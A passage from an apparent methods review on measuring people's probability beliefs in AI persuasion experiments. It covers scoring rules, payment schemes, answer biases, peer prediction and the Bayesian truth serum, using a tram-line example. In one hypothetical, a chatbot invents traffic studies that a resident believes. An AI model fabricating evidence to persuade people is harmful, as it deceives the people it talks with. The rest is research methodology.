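The resident names the row at which she would switch from the tram bet to the lottery. The researcher uses her answer to fill in her choices for all 100 rows, then draws a row at random and gives her the option she chose there. If the resident's credence is 0.7, she should switch at row 70, where the two options are equally good.

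If she switched at row 80 to seem more confident, the researcher might draw row 75, and she would get the tram bet, which she thinks has a 70% chance of paying, instead of a lottery with a 75% chance. If she switched at row 60, she might get a lottery with a 65% chance instead of the tram bet she preferred. In rows where the lie didn't change her choice, it would make no difference. She therefore can't gain from lying, and she doesn't need to combine probabilities to see this. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes by Healy, gives this as the main reason for preferring the list to the binarized rule.

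The list does give her a weaker incentive. If the rows are finely spaced, her chance of winning is

½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2

so a ten-point error costs her half a percentage point of winning chance, compared with a full point under the binarized rule.

### One payment for two reports

In a persuasion experiment, the researcher needs a probability report before the conversation and another after it. If both are honest, the researcher can use them directly in Bayes' rule, unlike the resident's marks on the agreement scale.

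Paying for both reports could distort the second. Suppose she first reported 0.90, and the conversation has since lowered her credence to 0.50. Under the quadratic rule, her first report will earn 0.99 if A is true and only 0.19 if it is false, so she has a reason to use the second report to insure against A being false. An honest second report would bring her total to 1.74 if A is true or 0.94 if it is false. If her utility is the square root of the total, she does better to report about 0.44, which would make the totals 1.67 and 1.00. The chatbot's measured effect on her credence would then be about 6 percentage points too large.

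The researcher can prevent this by tossing a coin to decide which of the two reports to pay for. Only the selected report affects the resident's payment, so she can't use the second to insure against a low payment for the first. The researcher should explain this before the first report but toss the coin only after the second, because a resident who knew which report counted could answer the other carelessly.

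The researcher needs the coin toss with the binarized rule too, because a resident who could win two prizes might value the second less than the first. The toss also halves what a resident expects to lose from an error in either report, but the researcher can offset this by doubling the prize.

Healy warns that the researcher must also observe the outcome, and be able to prove it to participants, before the experiment ends. Statement A can't be settled until two years after the line opens, and the resident may doubt that anyone will still pay her then. The researcher could pay a fixed fee if the city never builds the line. Under that rule, the resident's best report is her credence that traffic will fall, conditional on the line being built. Asking about a line that opened three years ago in a city she doesn't know would be easier, because the counts already exist and the researcher could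 pay her the same day. Neither approach helps with statement B, that the city should build the line. "Statements that no outcome will settle" discusses rewards that need no checkable answer.

### Other stakes in the outcome

All these rules assume that the resident has no other reason to care whether statement A is true. Suppose she owns a shop that heavy traffic is ruining, so extra money will be worth twice as much to her if traffic doesn't fall. A prize she wins when A is false is then worth twice as much to her as one she wins when A is true. The formula for reported odds halves her odds from 2.33 to 1.17, so she reports 0.54 instead of 0.70.

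She also reports 0.54 under the binarized rule and the list of choices, because they remove the effect of her attitude to the prize but not that of her shop. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation. They cite a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability from someone with a stake in the event unless the researcher knows that person's utility function completely.

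Experimenters sometimes create such stakes themselves. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could stake a bonus on the portfolio they had chosen. If the researchers had also paid them for an accurate probability that the portfolio would gain more than 5%, cautious participants who had staked the bonus would have had a reason to understate that probability, so that they would earn something if the portfolio did badly. Armantier and Treich show that when people can choose how much to bet on an event, their report stays the same over a range of credences, because they adjust the bet instead. Here too, the researcher can avoid the problem by paying for either the bet or the report, chosen at random. This works only for stakes the researcher controls, so it wouldn't work for the shop.

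A non-monetary stake can distort the probability a person reports. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, reporting a higher probability makes a person more likely to receive the bet on the event instead of the lottery. If the event is her own success in a test, she may prefer the bet because she likes her fate to depend on herself, and so overstate her probability of success. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli estimate that participants reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs to gain this control.

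### Honest reports of unfounded credences

A proper scoring rule rewards the resident for reporting the credence she has, even if she has no good reason for it. If the chatbot invents three traffic studies and she believes them, her credence in statement A might rise to 0.95. Her best report is then 0.95, and she expects a quadratic score of about 0.95. If the genuine evidence supports only 0.5, someone who knew that would expect her to score about 0.55. The researcher learns her credence from the report but still has to work out the rational benchmark from the evidence. Her score can't replace that calculation, because she gets almost the full point if the tram happens to succeed.

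Payment can also lead people to think harder, which may improve their credences. This helps in a forecasting competition, but in a persuasion experiment it can change what the researcher is trying to measure. A resident with €20 at stake may ask where the chatbot found studies that she would have accepted in an ordinary conversation.

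## How people answer probability questions in practice

The proofs behind proper scoring rules assume that the tram resident works out which report gives her the best chance of the prize and gives that report. A procedure is theoretically incentive-compatible if honesty is the best choice for someone who does this. It is behaviourally incentive-compatible if real people report honestly when they know what they can win.

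The economists David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson proposed the second standard in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, and set two conditions for meeting it. Telling people about the incentives should make their reports more honest. And when people choose among the gambles that the payment rule produces, with no mention of beliefs, most should choose the one that is best according to the theory. They tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, and it failed both conditions.

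### A known probability and an $8 prize

Researchers usually can't tell whether a probability report is honest, because they don't know the credence behind it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson avoided this problem by telling participants the correct probability. Students at a Pittsburgh laboratory saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then used a slider to report how likely the red urn was. They did this in ten rounds, for a prize of $8.

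About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. The instructions always stated that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. With full details, the screen also showed the student's chance of winning for each urn as she moved the slider. In the table, a report is false if it differed from the stated probability. The last column excludes stated probabilities of 50%.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False when the stated chance was 50% | False at other chances | Pulled towards 50% |
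|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Only 15% of students who had full details of how they would be paid gave the right answer in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accurate answers paid best. Among students with full details, wrong answers were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

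The payment rule may explain these errors. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. An honest report wins the prize with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins with probability 91% if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. A student looking at the two numbers on the screen sees that she can give up 5 percentage points in one case to gain 15 in the other, and may not notice that the first case is four times as likely. One student explained that an answer of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Dislike of risk doesn't seem to be the reason, since students' attitudes to risk did not predict their errors.

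In another version, students started with no details of the incentives but saw after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This supports the claim that knowing the incentives leads to false reports. It is weaker evidence that reports move towards the centre, because at stated chances other than 50%, reports shifted towards 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%, while reports shifted towards the nearer end of the scale rose from 15.4% to 27.5%.

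In the second condition, 162 people chose among the rule's gambles directly, knowing the chance that each half of the gamble would count. Most did not choose the best one. When the chance of red was 20%, 51% chose a gamble closer to the centre than the best one.

A pull of this size toward 50% would distort a persuasion experiment. At stated chances of 20% and 80%, the students' average report was close to a weighted average of 50%, with weight 0.29, and the right answer, with weight 0.71. If a conversation raised the resident's credence from 0.50 to 0.80, her odds would rise by a factor of 4. If she answered as the students did, her expected report would be 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.50, or about 0.71, which implies a factor of only about 2.5. She would seem to have underreacted, as a cautious person would under the quadratic rule.

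Incentive details also change answers when people have to estimate the probability themselves. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which students add numbers and estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. When students weren't given details of the payment, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well, which matches the original finding that men were more confident. When students were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Giving participants these details could also hide a real difference between two chatbots.

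In a replication report, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the centre bias by reanalysing the original data. This shows that the result holds under other analyses, but not that it would recur with new people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, tried to collect new data by asking people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, whose probabilities anyone can calculate, but he recruited only 8 of the 140 participants he had hoped for.

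### Paid and unpaid answers online

Most AI persuasion experiments recruit people online, where nobody can read the instructions aloud or answer their questions. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared three ways of asking for known probabilities in that setting: the binarized rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, and a simple question with no reward for accuracy. Compared with the simple question, errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule and somewhat larger under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. Both payment methods also took participants more time and effort. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, but not under the binarized rule.

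Payment had better results in an earlier experiment. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to the same two payment rules or a flat fee. They asked about dice rolls and similar events, political and historical facts, and how well other participants knew those facts. Average accuracy for dice and similar events did not differ between the three groups, but less-educated participants were more accurate under the payment rules.

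Many participants had trouble even before payment was involved. After two attempts, a third still got at least one question wrong about what the 0–100 belief scale meant. On six elementary probability questions, such as the chance that a die lands on an even number, 18% got none right. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method seemed hardest to understand. Participants got 47% of the questions about it right at the first attempt, compared with 73% for the binarized rule. They had to name a number directly, so this doesn't test the list of simple choices that Healy recommends.

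The main advantage of paying people for honest answers is that the payment can outweigh a motive to misreport, but neither experiment was well suited to testing this. Nobody has a reason to lie about a die, whereas a resident who supports the tram may enjoy exaggerating its benefits. *Belief elicitation*, a laboratory study of a two-player game, instead tested whether people's reported beliefs predicted their own behaviour. Beliefs reported under five paid methods did so better than unpaid answers, and the five methods did about equally well.

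If participants in an online persuasion experiment have a motive to misreport their beliefs, the binarized rule, presented without its numerical details, seems a reasonable choice. If they don't, a plain question may be just as good.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) used the binarized rule in this way to study how people respond to an AI's advice. The experiment showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each. For each photograph, participants reported the probability that the person was over 21 when it was taken. An "AI Assistant" then said either that the person was more likely over 21 or that they were more likely under 21, and participants could revise their answer.

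The researchers randomly chose one answer, from before or after the advice, to determine each participant's chance of a $6 bonus. Citing the Pittsburgh results, they told participants only that honest answers gave the best chance of winning, and explained the rule afterwards to anyone who wanted to know.

The response to the advice depended heavily on the first answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Average change |
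|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower | Over 21 | From 2.5% to 31.8% |
| Between 40% and 50% | Over 21 | Up about 8 points |
| 90% or higher | Over 21 | Less than 1 point |
| 90% or higher | Under 21 | From 97.6% to 77.6% |

The assistant said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so this advice had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. By Bayes' rule, it should move someone from 0.45 to about 0.69, a rise of 24 points, and someone from 0.10 to no more than 0.24. The unsure participants therefore moved too little and the confident ones too much. The ratio of 2.8 assumes that the assistant's mistakes were unrelated to the participants'. Since both judged the same photograph, the correct ratio may be lower, in which case the confident participants overreacted even more.

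Half the participants knew the assistant's accuracy, including how often its advice was correct for each age group, and they updated in much the same way as the rest. A flexible version of Grether's rule fitted the average answers worse than two rules that don't use likelihood ratios. Under one of these rules, people treat "more likely over 21" as an instruction to have a credence of at least 0.5. Someone at 0.10 moves part of the way towards 0.5, while someone at 0.70 doesn't move because their credence is already high enough.

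Participants may also have answered 2% without holding a considered credence of 0.02. Their first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, although answers of 96% or more were common. A person who hastily gave an extreme answer may take the assistant's disagreement as a reason to look again. A rational benchmark calculated from her first answer would then be much too strict, because it would treat a careless 2% as odds of 1 to 49.

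### Fifty per cent and other round numbers

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out that some people say 50% when they mean "I don't know", as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty".

How often this happens seems to depend on how a researcher asks. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, participants answered exactly 50 to the questions about facts and about other people's knowledge most often with the flat fee, less often with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method and least often with the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that the reward made people think until they had another number to give. But their instructions defined 50 as "totally uncertain", so even a careful participant could have answered 50 to express ignorance. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy scale encourages the same use of its midpoint by labeling it "Uncertain".

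In the age-guessing experiment, by contrast, Kovach and colleagues divided the scale into 25 equal bands and found that answers from 46% to 50% were the rarest. They made up 2.5% of first answers, compared with 14.1% for 96% to 100%. The slider had no starting position, and few people had to answer without any idea because everyone had a face to look at. A tram forecast may be more like Burdea and Woon's questions. A researcher who gets an answer of 50% could ask whether the resident thinks the two outcomes are equally likely or has no idea.

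Rounding causes smaller errors. If people round to the nearest 10 and their credences are spread evenly, the errors have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points and largely cancel in an average. Rounding distorts likelihood ratios more. If a resident's credence rises from 0.54 to 0.56, she has accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.08, but her answer rises from 50 to 60, which implies a ratio of 1.5. If her credence rises from 0.56 to 0.64, the ratio is 1.4, but her answer stays at 60. If her credence rises from 0.94 to 0.96, her answer rises from 90 to 100, which implies infinitely strong evidence.

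Answers near the centre may also come from people who do have a credence but aren't sure how to express it as a number. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber link such answers to cognitive uncertainty, a person's awareness that she may have got the probability wrong. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, describes the result as a mixture:

report = (1 − α) × credence + α × default

The default answer treats all the listed possibilities as equally likely, so with two possibilities it is 50%. The weight a person gives this default is α.

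Zihlmann tested this by changing the number of possibilities. He asked 101 people how likely they were to come first in a group of four. Those who had only to divide 100% between "first" and "not first" gave an average of 38%. Those who had to divide it among all four ranks gave first place 22%. The default differed by 25 points and the answers by 16, so α was about 16/25 = 0.64. Removing the default's share gives an average credence of

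(0.38 − 0.64 × 0.50) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

The average chance of coming first in a group of four is 25%, so the raw answers to the two-way question suggest that people were overconfident, while the corrected figure of 0.17 suggests that they were underconfident. The answers to the four-way question also give 0.17, but only because α was chosen to make the two averages agree. The correction has better support from Zihlmann's finding that corrected answers predicted real outcomes and people's own choices more accurately than raw answers did. He found the same sensitivity to the default among sports bettors and among 2,477 people who answered the German central bank's questions about inflation, although those answers differed by only 8 and 3 points.

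To use this method for statement A, an experimenter could ask half the residents how likely traffic is to fall by at least 10% and how likely it is not to. The other half would divide 100% among four possibilities: a rise or no change, a fall of less than 5%, a fall of 5% to 10%, and a fall of at least 10%. The correction applies only to averages, because each resident's own α remains unknown.

### How a fading default looks like persuasion

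Now suppose that a conversation changes α. The resident has a credence of 0.75 in statement A throughout, but at first she has hardly thought about trams and gives the default a weight of 0.6. She answers

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.60

After nine minutes on the subject, she feels able to name a number, so α falls to 0 and she answers 75%. Her answer has risen by 15 points, although she hasn't changed her mind about traffic.

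In general, if α goes from α₀ to α₁ and the credence stays the same, the report changes by

(α₀ − α₁) × (credence − default)

A resident with a credence of 0.25 would go from reporting 40% to reporting 25% in the same conversation, so the changes cancel out among people whose credences are evenly spread around 0.5. If the average credence is 0.60, the average report rises by 6 points. A control group that talks about cats and dogs won't show the same rise, because its members don't practice thinking about trams.

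Whether the drift exaggerates persuasion depends on which side the chatbot takes. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, and their chatbot argued against it. A drift away from 50 would have raised those ratings, so it can't explain why they fell. Moore and colleagues also had their chatbot argue against the side each participant leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues' count of strengthened beliefs is the measure most likely to exaggerate persuasion, because it covers people who started at 50 or already leaned the chatbot's way. Any of them who only became more willing to use the ends of the scale could be counted as persuaded.

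An experimenter can separate the two effects by randomly assigning residents to a chatbot that argues for the statement or one that argues against it. Suppose the average report rises by 10 points after the chatbot argues for the statement and falls by 4 after it argues against. If both conversations weaken the default equally and both chatbots are equally persuasive, the drift is (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points and the persuasion is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points.

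### Asking beforehand and paying for accuracy

A probability question may also influence the conversation that follows it. A resident who has just committed to 60% may defend that number, or may notice how little she knows and listen more carefully. Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that different ways of asking participants for their beliefs trigger different biases, so we can't assume a question is harmless.

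Some evidence suggests that asking people for probabilities repeatedly does little harm. Kovach and colleagues' participants answered 320 probability questions each, and how they responded to advice did not change noticeably over the experiment. In the Pittsburgh experiments, false reports became more common over time only when students received feedback about their chances of winning. But everyone in both studies answered a first question before receiving any information, so neither study tested how people would react to the information without that question. Clifford and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues did compare people who answered a first question with people who didn't, and found little or no effect, but their experiments did not involve chatbots. Researchers could check for this effect in an AI persuasion experiment by asking only a random half of participants for a probability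 beforehand.

One worry is that payment makes people scrutinise a chatbot's claims. Burdea and Woon found some support for this, since participants rewarded for accuracy answered 50 less often. But on average, payment did not help online participants report known probabilities more accurately, which is some evidence against it. Those questions gave participants little to scrutinise, though, and none of these experiments compared paid and unpaid participants talking with a persuasive chatbot.

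If the researcher mentions the reward only after the conversation, it can't affect how the resident listens, but it still gives the resident a reason to answer honestly. The researcher then can't pay for a report before the conversation, since that would reveal the reward. She could skip the first report and rely on random assignment to estimate the average effect, but she would need more participants and couldn't calculate an individual benchmark without knowing where each resident started. Or she could keep an unpaid first report and accept that it may be less honest than the second.

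### Manski's case for probability questions

Economists were long reluctant to ask people what they expected, and preferred to infer it from what they did. In his 2004 article *Measuring Expectations*, Charles Manski argued that this often can't work, because different combinations of expectations and preferences can lead to the same choice. The same expectation can also lead to different choices, as with the three investors who shared a credence of 0.65 but divided their money differently. Without a direct measure of expectations, a researcher has to assume what people believe in order to learn what they want, or vice versa.

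Manski also preferred probabilities to verbal answers. One person's "fairly likely" may be another's "very likely", but 70% has a fixed meaning, and researchers can compare it with other people's answers, the rules of probability and what later happens. Central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, now ask for probabilities of different inflation rates. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, tested five ways of getting the public to give such distributions and found that a method proposed by Manski worked well.

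Probability answers can be checked for error, which is a good reply to the doubts that the experiments in this section raise. We know that the Pittsburgh students erred by 17 points because there was a right answer to compare theirs with. People probably also round agreement ratings, retreat to the middle of the scale and become bolder after a conversation, but nobody can say by how much, since no rating is the correct one for a given state of mind.

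Manski's argument doesn't require everyone to have an exact probability in mind, and he recognised that many people's expectations are vaguer. Because this is possible, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson say researchers should consider asking for less precise answers and offering stronger rewards for them. For example, if theory predicts that people will act differently above a certain credence, it may be enough to find out whether their credence is above that level.

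A persuasion experiment could apply this idea to the rational benchmark. Suppose a resident's credence in statement A started at 0.5 and the evidence warranted 0.75. After the conversation, the researcher offers her a choice between €20 if A is true and a 75% chance of €20. If she prefers the first, her credence is above the benchmark. If her credence were 0.65, choosing the bet on A would lower her expected chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while a ten-point error under the binarized rule would lower it by only one. Her choice wouldn't show how far above 0.75 her credence was, and the researcher would still need a reliable measure of her starting credence.

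## Statements that no outcome will settle

Traffic counts will settle statement A two years after the tram line opens, but chatbots argue about many statements that no such count will ever settle. Suppose some residents have heard a rumour:

- Statement C: "In 1955, a car company secretly paid officials to close the city's old tram line."

Either the company paid or it didn't, so the resident can have a credence in C, as she can in A. But if the records burned long ago, a researcher can't check C and so can't pay her for an accurate probability. Most of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment raise the same problem. Statement B, that the city should build the new line, may be a different kind of statement. Two residents could agree on everything the tram will do and still disagree about B, and philosophers dispute whether one of them must be mistaken.

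Researchers have to classify statements as fact or opinion themselves, because participants do it badly. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were more likely to call a statement a fact if they agreed with it and an opinion if they didn't.

### Expert verdicts and related forecasts

For statement C, the researcher could use a substitute for the missing answer. She might ask three historians to study what remains of the archives and vote, then apply a proper scoring rule to the resident's report as if their verdict were the truth. But the resident then does best to report the probability that the historians will endorse C. If her credence in C is *p*, and she thinks they would endorse it with probability *a* if it is true and *b* if it is false, her best report is

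a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose her credence in C is 0.8. If she trusts the historians and sets *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, she should report 0.74. If she thinks the company destroyed the evidence and sets *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.05, she should report 0.09. A chatbot that restored her trust in historians could therefore raise her report from 0.09 to 0.74 without changing her credence in C.

The researcher could also ask for *a* and *b* and solve for *p*. For the distrustful resident, this requires dividing by *a* − *b*, which is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in her report changes the calculated credence by 20 points. The historians also need an incentive to answer honestly. *Collective Revelation* proposes a mechanism for experts that works without a known answer and adjusts for differences in how well informed they are.

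The same formula applies if the researcher asks for a related forecast, for example that a newspaper will find a document about the payments by the end of the year. If the resident gives this a probability of 0.3 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false, a rise in her credence in C from 0.5 to 0.8 raises her forecast only from 0.20 to 0.26. The payment rewards an honest credence in the forecast, not in C. The researcher can learn much about C from the forecast only if the document would almost certainly turn up if C were true and almost certainly not if C were false.

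### Peer prediction

Other participants' reports can also substitute for an outcome. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses proper scoring rules to reward people whose reports help to predict other people's reports (*Buying Private Data without Verification*, 2014).

Suppose each resident reads different material about the old tram and then says whether she believes C. Everyone, including the researcher, starts with a credence of 0.5 and agrees that 80% of residents would end up believing C if it is true and 40% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a resident who ends up believing C has a credence of 2/3 in it, and she expects another resident to say yes with probability

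2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67

A resident who ends up not believing it has a credence of 1/4, and for her the same calculation gives 0.50.

The researcher therefore treats "yes" as a forecast of 0.67 that a randomly chosen resident will say yes and "no" as a forecast of 0.50, then scores the forecast by the quadratic rule. If the other residents answer honestly, a believer expects a score of 0.78 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no", so she should tell the truth.

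The method rewards people for answering honestly, not for reporting their credence. The researcher can translate "yes" into 2/3 only because every believer in the example has the same credence. Real residents who say yes might have a credence of 0.55 or 0.99, and the payment gives them no reason to reveal which.

It is also stable for all the residents to say yes whatever they believe, and each then scores 1 − (1 − 0.67)² = 0.89, more than honesty earns. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction. The other is that the researcher must know the starting probabilities. The paper also notes that people in laboratory experiments did not always tell the truth under such payments. The method also needs one person's information to be related to another's. *Theorist Toolbox*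 (2026) points out that if it isn't, always giving the same answer pays at least as well as honesty.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know the starting probabilities. Each participant gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer then earns an information score:

information score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

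The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* predictions. If 40% of people endorse an answer and the average prediction was 30%, everyone who endorsed it scores ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29. If 60% endorse an answer and the average prediction was 70%, they score about −0.15. The serum rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

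Respondents do better by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion take it as a sign that others hold it too. In the rumour example, people who believe it predict that 67% will say yes, and the rest predict 50%.

| | Share who say yes | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If C is true | 80% | 63% | 0.24 | −0.59 |
| If C is false | 40% | 56% | −0.34 | 0.34 |

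A believer, whose credence is 2/3, expects about 0.05 from saying yes and −0.28 from saying no. A non-believer, whose credence is 1/4, expects −0.19 from yes and 0.11 from no. Both do best by answering honestly, and neither needs to know whether C is true.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out the assumptions the proof needs. Participants must start with the same view of how opinions might be distributed, and their views may differ only because each has her own opinion. Opinions must be independent given the true distribution, and the group must be large. Under these assumptions, the honest equilibrium also has a higher average information score than any other equilibrium, which is an advantage over peer prediction.

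The assumptions imply that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction about others. But two residents who believe C, one because of a documentary and the other because of her grandfather, may well make different predictions about what their neighbours believe. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) objects that this implication is not reasonable in any known practical setting, and proposes a mechanism that relies on a shared starting view and a restriction on how people update.

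*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, cites two conditions that Prelec said weaken the incentive. People may already know how common each opinion is, for example from opinion polls, or they may give the same answer for different reasons. Disagreement among the predictions also inflates scores. If half the participants predict that 10% will give an answer and half predict 50%, the geometric mean of their predictions is 22%, while the arithmetic mean is 30%. If 40% actually give that answer, it scores 0.58 with the geometric mean, instead of 0.29 with the arithmetic mean.

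The Bayesian truth serum suits questions with a fixed set of answers, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). A researcher could use it to reward participants for reporting a rough credence by offering ten bands of probability as answers, from "0–10%" to "90–100%". But participants would also have to predict how many people choose each band, and the score would treat 61% and 69% as the same answer but 69% and 71% as unrelated answers.

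Tests on people have been encouraging, though they concerned simpler matters. Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People paid by the serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) notes that the serum also worked better than a solemn oath. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about research misconduct and told some of them that the serum would determine a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

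The psychologists may have responded to the announcement that the method rewards truth rather than to the scores, which they could hardly have calculated. They also already knew whether they had falsified data, whereas a resident asked about statement C has to form a judgment before reporting it. Neither experiment tested whether the serum elicits that kind of judgment as a probability.

### Paid answers to partisan questions

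The researcher can pay for accuracy on statement A but not on C. Experiments on political facts give some idea of how much difference this makes, because researchers can compare answers given with and without payment for accuracy.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked representative samples of Americans about unemployment, the federal debt and similar matters in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Republicans tended to overstate how good conditions were, and Democrats tended to understate it. Among partisans with no incentive for accuracy, 39.6% of answers were wrong in their party's favor and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Offering $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

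In the 2008 survey, the researchers did not pay a third group but told them it was really important to answer as accurately as they could. This group's bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people with neither incentive. Both incentives seemed to reduce bias less when the questions mentioned President Bush, although that difference could be due to chance.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid for correct answers. Payment narrowed the gap between the parties by slightly more than half, and also paying people for admitting that they didn't know narrowed it further.

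One explanation is that people know the less flattering answer but give the flattering one to support their side, which is the insincere form of expressive responding. Another is that many people don't know the answer and work one out from their opinion of the president, unless something makes them think harder. If the first explanation is right, payment reveals a credence the person already had, but if the second is right, payment changes the credence, and the unpaid answer was an honest report of a hasty judgment.

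Some people do misreport their beliefs. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017 and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. It is hard to believe that so many Republicans misjudged what they saw.

Researchers disagree about how common insincere answers are. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, tried several ways of discouraging them on political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that insincerity was limited. Such rumours resemble statement C more than unemployment figures do. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, find the evidence for insincerity on divisive political matters limited and ambiguous. They argue that people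 often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change, so an incentive can change a reported belief without revealing a more firmly held one.

A more recent experiment by Matthew Graham prevented paid participants from looking up the answers. In spring 2025, he asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). A $2 bonus for a correct prediction reduced the gap between the parties only from 0.44 to 0.38 standard deviations, which was not significant. People offered the bonus took longer and searched for more information, so they do seem to have tried harder. Across 44 American studies, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding narrowed the gap by only about a quarter on average.

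Sincere beliefs can also depart from the evidence in a partisan direction. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to estimate numbers such as crime rates, giving a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Participants then received a message that their figure was too high or that it was too low. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they judged which. Because they considered both errors equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source, and the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. Yet participants thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. Thaler could identify this error without estimating the strength of any argument, which few experiments on political persuasion can do.

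The appeal for accuracy is the most useful of these tools for statement C because it requires no known answer, but the researcher would have to drop the part in which Prior and colleagues promised to show people how many questions they had answered correctly.

### The case for credences in what should be done

People talk as if they had credences in statements like B. The resident may be fairly sure that the city should build the tram line, and surer that it shouldn't demolish a school to make room. She may later decide that she was wrong. She can also reason from B: if the city should build the line, it should start saving now; it should build the line; so it should start saving now. This argument works only if B means the same thing both times, yet she isn't recommending anything in the "if" clause. A claim that can be true or false would easily explain all this.

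Philosophers who study moral uncertainty take confidence in moral claims seriously as a guide to action. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that eating meat is gravely wrong might give it up, much as she would avoid a 20% risk of a serious accident.

A researcher can measure the resident's credence in B without a bet. She asks whether the resident is more confident of B or of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red, then varies the number of red balls until the resident is equally confident of both. No payment can depend on B, so the method relies on the resident's wish to answer honestly.

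With credences in B, even a limited rational benchmark becomes possible. Suppose the resident's credence in B would be 0.8 if she were sure that the tram will cut traffic, and 0.3 if she were sure that it won't. When her credence in statement A rises from 0.50 to 0.75, her credence in B should go from

0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.55

to

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675

This tests only whether she is consistent with her own view of how A bears on B. A chatbot could change that view with a moral argument, and nobody knows how to assign a likelihood ratio to a moral argument.

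### Certitude, importance and robustness

Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, hold that someone who asserts B expresses approval of the tram or a plan to support it, and is not primarily describing a fact. Approval can be strong or weak, but strongly favouring something is different from thinking it probable. If they are right, a mark of 70 for B may record only an attitude, not a credence.

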